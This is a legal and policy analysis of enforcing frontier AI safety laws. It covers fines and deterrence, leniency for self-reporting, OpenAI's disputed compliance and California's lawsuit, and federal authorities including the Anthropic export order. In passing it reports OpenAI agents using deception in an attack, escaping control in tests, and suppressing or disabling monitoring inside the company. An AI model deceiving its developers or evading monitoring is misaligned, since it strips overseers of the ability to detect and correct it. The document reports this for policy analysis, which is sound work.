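Daily fines pressure a company to end a continuing breach, such as a missing safety plan. They deter the breach if the daily fine, multiplied by p, exceeds the daily gain. At p = 0.2, a fine of $1 million a day deters breaches worth less than $200,000 a day. The early release in the example is worth almost $3 million a day, and the developer would face at most $7 million in fines for the week. Daily fines are therefore weakest when the whole benefit of a breach comes in the first few days, as it might in a race to launch a model before a competitor.

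The FRONTIER Act's emergency penalty is stronger because officials would be watching for a breach, so the chance of being fined might be close to 100%. But a model that earned $5 billion a year would bring in $13.7 million a day, more than the maximum fine. The profit would be smaller, since some of that revenue would pay for running the model. The bill would also require a court to order compliance once the government proved a breach, so the government would not have to rely on the fine alone.

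New York triples its maximum penalty for later violations. This seems fair, since a first breach may be a mistake, but the higher maximum reaches few offenders when detection is poor. If a company has a one in five chance of being penalized for each breach, it will on average have committed five by the time of its first penalty. A company's first serious breach may also be the one that causes a disaster.

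Making a company repay its gains takes away the profits of a breach that the state discovers, but repayment alone cannot deter a company that sometimes escapes detection. If a developer gains $20 million and p, the chance of being caught, is 0.2, it would repay $4 million on average and keep $16 million. To deter it, the state would need to add a fine of more than $80 million to the repayment, for a total of more than $100 million. American criminal law allows fines of up to twice the offender's gain, but a fine of that size is enough on its own only when p is above one half. Courts would also struggle to calculate how much a developer gained by skipping a test, because they would have to estimate what would have happened if the developer had run it.

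Personal liability applies to the people who make the decision. A chief executive may accept a fine that shareholders will pay, but be unwilling to risk prison. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order, or wilfully directed someone else to break one, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The bill's penalties for ordinary breaches do not include prison.

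Personal liability for executives is hard to enforce when it depends on proving what they knew. Since 2002, American chief executives have risked prison if they knowingly certify false financial reports. But in 2005 a jury acquitted the first one tried under that law, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth. Personal liability could also fall on the wrong person if a company names a safety manager as responsible for the plan but lets its commercial executives decide when to release models. Liability should therefore fall on whoever has the power to stop a release.

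### Objections to large fines

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act fine a developer for failing to report a critical safety incident, not for having one. This reduces the most practical worry about large fines, which is that companies will hide incidents for fear of them. A developer has a motive to stay silent mainly when the report would reveal a broken promise or a false statement.

Aviation regulators deal with this by promising leniency. An American pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if the violation did not involve a crime or an accident and the pilot has a clean recent record. NASA removes the names before it shares ordinary reports with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the safety regulator. The FAA's own programme for companies is a closer model for AI. An airline can avoid a fine if it discloses an unintentional breach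 before the FAA learns of it, and also stops the breach and fixes the cause.

If leniency covers deliberate breaches, a developer could release its model early, earn $20 million, confess the next week and pay nothing. Louis Kaplow and Shavell addressed this in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) by proposing that a confessing company pay slightly less than staying silent would cost on average. If a silent company has a 0.2 chance of paying the full $120 million fine, silence costs an average of $24 million. A company that confesses could pay $23 million, which is less than the average cost of silence but more than the $20 million gain.

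This approach needs a large starting fine. Under a $1 million cap, a developer that stays silent would pay an average of $200,000, and it might expect to lose more than that in legal fees and bad publicity by reporting. SB 53 lets a court consider severity but doesn't guarantee a lower fine for a developer that reports promptly. A clear statutory discount would be more useful, since the developer has to decide whether to report before it knows which judge will hear the case.

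Large fines may also encourage developers to write vague safety plans, which is harder to prevent. Each precise commitment increases a developer's legal risk. A developer can reduce that risk by replacing a promise to withhold any model above a certain test score with a promise to "consider appropriate action", which is almost impossible to break.

A developer can also weaken its plan before acting. Because SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a change, the developer could drop the promised week of testing, release the model the next day, and publish and explain the change weeks later. To penalise the developer, the Attorney General would have to show that the plan still required the test on the day of release. A higher fine would give developers more reason to do this. It would be better to set legal minimum standards, as the FRONTIER Act would, and to require developers to publish a change before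 they rely on it.

Companies may also fear ruinous fines for trivial errors. The FRONTIER Act requires summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable. If a developer published one in the wrong format and noticed 100 days later, the maximum penalty would be $100 million, the same as for 100 days of ignoring its safety plan.

No sensible court would impose that much for a formatting error, but legislators should not leave the amount entirely to judges. Polinsky and Shavell explain that penalties should rise with the harm, so that someone who commits a small offence still has a reason not to commit a larger one. A law could give developers 30 days to correct a minor mistake and reserve the highest fines for deliberate breaches, false statements and concealed incidents. SB 53 partly does this by linking the amount to severity, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets only maximum penalties for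 breaches of its ordinary duties.

The Eighth Amendment also prohibits excessive fines, and in 2019 the Supreme Court confirmed that this applies to the states. The leading case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), concerned a reporting offence. A traveller had failed to declare $357,144 in cash when leaving the country, and the government tried to keep all of it. The Court ruled that taking the full amount would be "grossly disproportional" to the offence, because the money was lawful and the failure to report it had caused little harm.

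A developer could cite that case against a large fine for a late document. The case would help less if the developer had deliberately skipped a test for biological weapons risk. California's courts consider how much the defendant was at fault, the harm, the penalties for similar conduct and the defendant's ability to pay. Ability to pay supports large fines for rich companies. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the appeal court rejected the company's claim that the penalty was excessive.

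The deterrence formula does not fit this test well. Dividing by p raises a company's fine to offset its chance of escaping detection, whereas a judge asks how serious the particular breach was. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive damages awards above nine times the victim's loss would be constitutional. Civil penalties follow a different rule, but the comparison suggests that a fine of five times the gain is easier to defend than one of fifty times. Raising the chance of detection would therefore reduce the necessary fine and make it less vulnerable to legal challenge.

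### When no fine is large enough

Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company has too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds its assets, because it can lose no more than it owns. Raising a fine or damages award above the amount that would bankrupt the company therefore does not deter it further.

Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and its model might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. A safeguard that costs $100 million would reduce the chance of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard is worth $1 billion to society, ten times its cost. But it is worth at most $50 million to the developer, which can lose no more than its $50 billion. A developer that cared only about money would not buy the safeguard, even if it were certain to be held liable for any harm it caused.

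The problem is worse for a company that is close to failure. It has little to lose, and a risky release might save it. A company that expects a rival to overtake it may reason the same way.

Fining a developer for omitting the safeguard, without waiting for a catastrophe, avoids much of this problem because the fine has to outweigh only what the developer saves by omitting it. The developer saves $100 million, so at p = 0.2 the fine must exceed $500 million. That is a very large fine, but a company with $50 billion can pay it. This is a strong argument for penalizing developers that break their safety plans, but it works only if the plan requires the safeguard.

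Compulsory insurance could make more money available to victims. American nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of cover for each site and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more. An insurer that had to pay for an AI accident would have a reason to inspect the developer. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. They would also limit their cover, so the largest losses would still fall on the public.

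For dangers of that size, the government needs the power to stop a developer before the harm occurs, as the emergency orders in AB 1 and the FRONTIER Act would allow. But officials should not use these orders in place of fines, because an order meant to contain a danger should end when the danger does, even if the developer deserves a larger penalty.

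## From suspected breach to penalty: evidence, investigators and courts

The size of a penalty matters only if the state can find a breach and prove it. By early December 2026, no court had imposed a penalty under SB 53, and the similar laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 several times. California had also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but the title page of its complaint cites two older laws rather than SB 53.

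California and New York punish the same four acts by a large developer, and Illinois copied much of this scheme:

- failing to publish or send a required document, or leaving out required content
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following the safety plan
- breaking its own safety plan

A missing document is the easiest violation to prove, because anyone can check the developer's website. To punish a failure to report an incident, the state must first learn of the incident and then show that it meets the narrow legal definition. A false statement is even harder to prove, because the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state therefore needs evidence of what the company knew at the time, which usually means internal messages.

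The FRONTIER Act would cover fewer false statements than New York's law. In the July text from the U.S. House, the main ban applies only to transparency reports, and only when the developer knows the statement is inaccurate. A company that falsely told a newspaper it had followed its safety plan could be liable in New York but not under that part of the federal bill.

### Who can act at each stage

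| Stage | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a breach | Emergency office, from incident reports; Attorney General, from whistleblowers | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and Attorney General; private auditors from 2028 | Under Secretary, auditors and licensed verifiers |
| Demanding documents | Attorney General, under older laws | Attorney General, under older laws; the office, by making rules | Attorney General, under older laws | Under Secretary and Attorney General can see verifiers' evidence; no subpoena power |
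| Finding a breach and setting the penalty | State court, if the Attorney General sues | State court, if the Attorney General sues; the office for disclosure statements | State court, if the Attorney General sues; the agency for disclosure statements | Federal court, if the federal or a participating state attorney general sues |
| Appeal | Higher state courts | Higher state courts; a court can also review the office's fines | Higher state courts; a court can also review the agency's fines | Federal court of appeals |

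Law firms disagree about the role of New York's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, says the department has broad enforcement authority. Davis Polk, in *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026), describes a much narrower role.

The act's text, as the New York State Senate published it, supports Davis Polk. Section 1427 lets the Attorney General sue over all four acts. Section 1428 lets the department's new office fine a developer, after notice and a hearing, only for operating without a current disclosure statement, putting false information in it, or failing to pay its share of the office's costs. The office could not fine a developer for breaking its safety plan. The fine is $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, plus any unpaid share.

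The office's power to make rules is much broader, which may explain the disagreement. If it required safety plans to be filed, for instance, the Attorney General could sue any developer that refused. The two bodies' powers also overlap, because a disclosure statement is a document that the act requires. A developer that never filed one could face both a daily fine and a lawsuit.

The penalty provisions in New York's act have gaps. The daily fine applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act does not define. A court would probably take it to mean a large developer's frontier model, but a defence lawyer would raise the point. Davis Polk also notes that the act forbids smaller developers to make false statements about catastrophic risk but provides no penalty if they do. The Attorney General would have to use another law, such as the state's general ban on repeated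 fraud or illegality in business.

### Breaking a plan the developer wrote

The Midas Project's first complaint, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose hacking ability OpenAI had rated "high" under its Preparedness Framework. The group argued that a "high" rating required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

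OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence this one could. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. But when the state seeks a penalty, judges want to know that the defendant had clear notice of what the law forbade. A developer could therefore benefit from writing an unclear safety plan. A legislature could prevent this by telling courts to read the plan as a reasonable outsider would have read it on the day of the alleged breach.

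The group's second complaint, in September, looks stronger. In May OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for risks of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and then place the model in one of three tiers for each risk.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), none of the models' published safety reports mentioned the tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident of its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit regulatory requirements. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness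 Framework and placed Astra in the highest category for hacking.

That answer is reasonable for hacking but weak for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it broke its plan. If it assigned them and kept them private, it may have followed the plan but breached a separate duty, because SB 53 requires large developers to summarise in their transparency reports the assessments they made under their plans. Only OpenAI's internal records could show which happened.

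Neither complaint had led to a penalty by early December. The September complaint shows that outsiders can detect a breach with little effort if a plan includes a specific commitment whose result should be public. But they could not have told from a published report whether OpenAI had run a test properly. The case also suggests that the law would work better if it required each developer to name a single document as its binding plan, because a company with two overlapping frameworks can answer a complaint about one by pointing to the other.

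### California's case against OpenAI

California's emergency office decided early on that the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, the office's deputy director for homeland security, said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

OpenAI published its longer account, which strengthened the case that its agents had used deception, only 16 days later. Snow's statement does not bind the Attorney General, but OpenAI could cite it if taken to court for failing to report. If the agency in charge thought no report was due, a judge would be reluctant to punish the company for reaching the same view.

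Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. At the end of that month, the state served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding demand for evidence (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The power to do so came from California's Government Code, not SB 53. The code lets the head of a state department demand documents and testimony during an investigation, before filing any lawsuit, and ask a court to enforce the demand. The Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

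The California Attorney General's Office filed its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on November 16. In it, Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded to the subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. But OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

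OpenAI may not have had to report any of those 80 incidents, because SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A separate disclosure from early October comes closer to the law's definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI said that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If this happened outside a test and increased catastrophic risk enough, OpenAI had to report it to the emergency office. The public cannot check whether OpenAI did, because the reports are confidential.

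The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies and of misleading customers and the public about its safeguards. These accusations resemble two of the four acts that SB 53 punishes, but the title page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers activities that endanger or obstruct the community.

Those laws give the state more options than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, whereas SB 53 provides only a capped penalty. The unfair competition law also covers any "unlawful" business practice, so the state can use it to add a breach of SB 53 to the case. The state has four years to sue under that law. SB 53 sets no time limit of its own, and California generally gives the state only one year to claim a statutory penalty.

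OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The judge will have to decide whose account of the subpoenas is right. The dispute exposes a weakness in the state laws. Unlike the EU's law, they set no specific fine for stonewalling an investigator, so a developer that gives evasive answers risks little until a judge orders it to give better ones.

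### Whistleblowers, auditors and handovers

An employee can save investigators months of argument over documents. If a safety researcher tells the Attorney General that a manager cancelled a test by email on June 4, the state can demand that email. That demand is much harder for a company to evade than a request for everything it knows about its incidents.

SB 53 lets covered employees take such information to the Attorney General or the federal government. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins's *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI*. If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the retaliation, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way otherwise. This is good protection for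 the few people it covers, mostly safety staff.

New York's act has no whistleblower protections, as Davis Polk points out, and neither does the July version of the FRONTIER Act. New York's general labour law does protect workers who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but a researcher deciding whether to risk their career by reporting would feel safer with a clause that mentioned AI safety plans.

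Auditors may never hear about a cancelled test, but they can compare the whole plan with the company's records every year. Under the FRONTIER Act, every large developer, including those too small to need a licensed verifier, would have to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its plan, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

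A report of a material deviation would give the government most of what it needs for a case, but the Attorney General would receive a redacted copy. An official who thought a redaction was excessive in one of the separate assessments by licensed verifiers could ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days. The bill has no such procedure for the yearly audits. It should extend the procedure to them, because a developer may most want to redact the passage that proves the breach.

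Evidence helps enforcement only if it reaches the right office. In California, the emergency office holds the incident reports and the Attorney General hears from whistleblowers. Neither has to tell the other, though Goodwin explains in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) that either may share incident reports with other parts of government. Suppose an incident report describes a model escaping through a connection that the developer had promised in its plan to block. An emergency official focused on containment might not notice the broken promise. If a lawyer discovered the report 14 months later, the one-year limit for an SB 53 penalty might already have passed.

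New York's duty to consider forwarding reports reduces this risk, and Illinois's double filing avoids it. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opted in would receive incident reports, but no clause would send the reports to the federal Attorney General, who has the main responsibility for suing. The Under Secretary could presumably share them, although the bill restricts access to staff with a specific need to know.

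The simplest solution is to send the prosecutor a copy of every incident report immediately, under the same confidentiality rules. Developers would probably be only slightly less candid, since the receiving body can already forward what they send.

### Suing or fining

An attorney general can sue quickly, but a final judgment takes much longer. California sued OpenAI less than four months after the company announced the attack. It sued Johnson & Johnson over its pelvic mesh implants in 2016, won at trial in 2020 and kept most of the penalty on appeal in 2022. The appeal court removed about $42 million because the state had not proved what the company's sales representatives had told doctors. A frontier developer might replace its models a dozen times during a six-year case.

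An agency that can fine companies directly usually acts faster, especially on simple breaches. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration must cite an employer within six months of a safety violation, and many employers pay or settle without a trial. A company that contests everything can still delay an agency for years, because it can go to court after the agency decides.

Prosecutors also have to hire expertise that a specialist regulator would develop through its daily work. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The office has also set up a programme for AI oversight and accountability, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. These specialists will have to divide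 their time between safety plans and other cases, such as chatbots that harm children.

Politics affects both kinds of enforcer. Voters elect the attorneys general of all three states, which gives them a reason to sue a famous company after a frightening incident but little reason to pursue a late quarterly summary. An agency needs developers' cooperation every week, so it may prefer a quiet warning to a public fight. New York's office also answers, through its superintendent, to a governor who may want AI companies to invest in the state.

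The president can fire the federal Attorney General, so the FRONTIER Act's provision for state lawsuits is valuable. But once the federal government sued a developer, no participating state could sue it for the same violation, and a judge would have to pause any state case already under way. The state case could resume only if the federal one ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to the developer could therefore file a narrow case, settle it for a small penalty and leave the states unable to pursue the violation. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a participating state object to the settlement before a judge approved it.

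Courts have the advantage on fairness because the developer can question witnesses and see the evidence, and the judge works for neither side. OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out is about a different kind of fairness. A prosecutor can choose one company from several with similar problems, while a regulator that checks every developer on the same schedule has less room to do that. Bonta's position is particularly awkward because his office helped oversee OpenAI's restructuring and his department is sponsoring new AI safety bills. None of this makes the lawsuit wrong, but it makes it easy for OpenAI to call the suit political.

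An agency can also be fair if a separate body judges its cases. Employers, for example, can contest workplace safety fines before a review commission that is independent of the inspectors. New York could use this model to let its office fine developers for missing documents, late incident reports and unanswered questions, all of which are easy to establish. The Attorney General would still take alleged false statements and violations of safety plans to court, where both sides could call experts. California would gain more from this change because it must now sue even over a late summary. With penalties capped at $1 million, prosecutors may never think such a lawsuit worthwhile.

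### *Jarkesy* and its successors

Congress has less freedom than the states to let an agency impose fines itself. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had imposed a $300,000 penalty on a hedge fund manager, George Jarkesy, and his firm after a hearing before one of its own judges. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Jarkesy and his firm had a right to a jury trial in federal court. It reasoned that the penalty was meant to punish and deter, and that securities fraud closely resembles the fraud claims that juries decided when the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees civil juries, came into force.

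*Jarkesy* did not end all in-house fines. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court had allowed them for breaches of workplace safety rules, which had no equivalent in the common law. In *Jarkesy*, the Court left that precedent standing but interpreted it narrowly.

Lower courts have since disagreed about how broadly *Jarkesy* applies. In 2025 a federal appeals court in New Orleans threw out a $57 million fine that the Federal Communications Commission had imposed on AT&T for mishandling customers' location data. Courts in New York and Washington upheld similar fines on Verizon and T-Mobile, partly because a company could refuse to pay and get a jury trial when the government sued to collect. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to consider the conflict.

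Two other 2025 decisions by the federal appeals court in Philadelphia are more useful for AI. The court ruled that the Labor Department could not use its own judges to penalise a farm for breaking its promises to foreign workers, because the case resembled a contract dispute. But it let the Federal Aviation Administration fine a paint company in-house for a badly packed hazardous shipment, because that safety rule did not derive from the common law.

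On this reasoning, a federal AI office could probably fine a developer for failing to file a safety plan, because only a modern statute could create the duty to file one. A fine for a false statement about risk would be much more like the one in *Jarkesy*. Breaking a safety plan is the hardest case to classify, because the government would call it a breach of a safety rule, while the developer would compare it to a broken promise and ask for a jury.

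The FRONTIER Act avoids the question by sending every penalty to a federal court. This is slower, but a developer could not overturn a fine on the ground that the wrong body had imposed it. To speed up the procedure, Congress could let the Under Secretary propose a fine, which the developer could either pay or refuse by demanding a jury trial before owing anything. Many companies would probably pay the proposed fine for minor breaches.

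*Jarkesy* does not prevent New York or Illinois from fining developers directly, because the Supreme Court has never applied the Seventh Amendment's civil jury right to the states. State constitutions have their own jury guarantees, but these can be narrower. In 2020 California's Supreme Court ruled that a company facing civil penalties under the state's unfair competition law, one of the two laws in the OpenAI case, has no right to a jury. A judge without a jury may therefore decide whether OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

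## Extending an existing regulator's mandate

California, New York and Illinois each passed a statute to give their new AI duties to existing agencies. A regulator's mandate can be extended more quickly if the agency reads an old statute to cover AI, or if a president or governor directs it to take on the work.

### Three routes compared

The fastest way to extend a regulator's mandate to AI is to interpret an existing statute as covering it, because the agency doesn't need anyone's vote. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours. This approach is also the least legally secure, since a court may decide that the statute never gave the agency that power. The agency can withdraw an interpretation issued by letter in a day, but it normally has to invite public comment again before repealing one issued as a formal rule.

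Executive direction usually takes weeks or months. A president can tell agencies what to prioritise, but cannot impose a duty on a private company without legal authority, which usually means a statute. An order that only invites developers to cooperate is therefore legally safe, but developers can refuse. The next president can also undo it easily. President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

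A new statute is the slowest route. California took a year to enact SB 53 after its governor vetoed SB 1047, and Congress has still not passed a frontier AI law. But a statute can create the duty, the penalty and the budget together, and it stays in force until the legislature repeals it or it reaches a set expiry date.

| Route | Speed | Legal safety | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old statute, new reading | 1st | 3rd | 2nd as a formal rule; a letter may last only days |
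| Executive direction | 2nd | 2nd, if cooperation is voluntary | 3rd |
| New statute | 3rd | 1st | 1st |

Governments can combine these routes. Biden ordered the Commerce Department to demand information from developers under a 1950 law, so the requirement depended on both that law and the president's support.

### What existing federal laws could do

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a survey for the think tank Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked whether the federal government could track and license frontier AI without new legislation. Their short answer was "no". But receiving a safety plan is a much smaller task than licensing a model, so some of the laws they examined could still be useful.

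Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the government to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and Commerce used it to make developers report on their training, the security of their model weights and their safety test results. Critics objected that the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues found this unconvincing because safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product. They were more troubled that the reports had to be continuous, whereas earlier surveys under section 705 had recorded an industry's condition at a particular time.

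A president could probably use section 705 to obtain an existing safety plan in full. Requiring a developer to write a plan would be harder, and the section offers no clear way to make the developer follow it. The maximum fine for wilfully refusing to answer is only $10,000, although a court can also impose up to a year in prison. A developer that lied in its answer could be prosecuted under the general law against false statements to the government.

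The Act is also a poor basis for a permanent system because Congress renews it for short periods. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and a lapse in October and November 2025. Congress later set most of the Act, including Section 705, to expire on September 30, 2026, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill to add five years. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists a few powers that do not expire, including one that protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out agreements the president has approved. Developers could use that protection to agree on common safety standards.

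A president could also use the Act against a developer's safeguards. The Act came up in the Pentagon's February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic, which had sought limits on military use of its models (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a more natural choice to police false safety plans because it can act against companies that deceive their customers. It has long treated breaking a published privacy policy as deception. A hospital that bought access to a model partly because the developer promised certain safety tests would have a similar complaint if the developer skipped them. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which may be difficult when it appears in a technical document that few of them read.

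The FTC can also order companies to file special reports. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about companion chatbots. It could likewise order large developers to submit their full safety plans, but it has no general power to make them write them.

The FTC's main weakness is that it usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can instead impose or negotiate an order that forbids further deception, often for 20 years, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order about privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. An order can also require a compliance programme and outside assessments, which would come close to a compulsory safety plan for the developer concerned. But a later commission can cancel such an order. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its year-old order against Rytr, a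 maker of AI writing software, to support the Trump administration's AI policy.

Securities law became more relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic went public, as Google's parent company, Microsoft and Meta already had. A listed company must describe the important risks to its business and report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Theft of a leading model's weights would probably qualify. Securities law doesn't require a safety plan, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or shareholders can sue over a false one if it misled investors about something important. Investors who bought shares in Anthropic's public offering can also sue if the offering documents were materially false, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

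The SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had compromised, is a useful precedent. The company had described its security practices in a statement on its website. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let the SEC pursue its claim that this statement was fraudulent. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025. A safety plan on a developer's website could expose the developer to a similar claim, but only if the misleading part would matter to investors. They might not care that a developer skipped a test for biological weapons risk if no scandal followed.

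Cyber incident reporting would help least. A 2022 law will make operators of critical infrastructure report major incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. The law concerns attacks on a company's own systems, so it might cover the theft of model weights but not a model that deceives its developer. It also limits regulators' use of a report to punish the company that filed it.

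A separate law from 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that a stopgap measure keeps the law in force only until December 11, 2026. The law does not concern safety plans, but developers may be slower to warn one another about attacks if it lapses.

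| Existing law | Could it compel a safety plan? | Could it punish a false one? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | It could demand an existing plan, but probably not a new one | Only for lies to the government |
| Export controls | Only indirectly, as a condition of a licence | Only for lies to the government |
| FTC's power over deception | Only from a company under an FTC order | Yes, if it misleads customers; usually no fine for a first offence |
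| Securities law | No | Yes, if it misleads investors |
| Cyber incident reporting | No | No |

The FTC's power is the best of these for punishing a false plan. The FTC would need no new reading of the statute to use it, and it can act against a broken promise as well as a false description. None of the five laws gives an agency a general power to make developers write safety plans.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

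On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

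The letter followed a warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. A law professor gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

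Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce can send these letters without inviting public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had regularly used them to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never for a restriction this broad.

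The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule about exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, which is an odd basis for a restriction on all foreigners.

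It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. Commerce said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

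Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on that model's answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts this argument, because export rules treat finished software more leniently than source code even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the finished software. Rozenshtein considers another theory, that an answer may itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled cyber tool. That might justify blocking dangerous answers, but it is a weak reason to deny foreign users harmless ones, such as recipes.

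Commerce eased the order on June 26. Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, 18 days after the first letter (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

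The criticism came from both parties. Two Democratic and two Republican House members, including Jay Obernolte, wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had and whether other models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had skipped the consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, said at a July hearing that other departments had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

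Others objected to the policy itself. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has flaws that need patching, and asks whether the government now has a kill switch for all of it. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls encourage foreign customers to switch to other countries' products. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) think that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI and that the United States could regulate it better at home.

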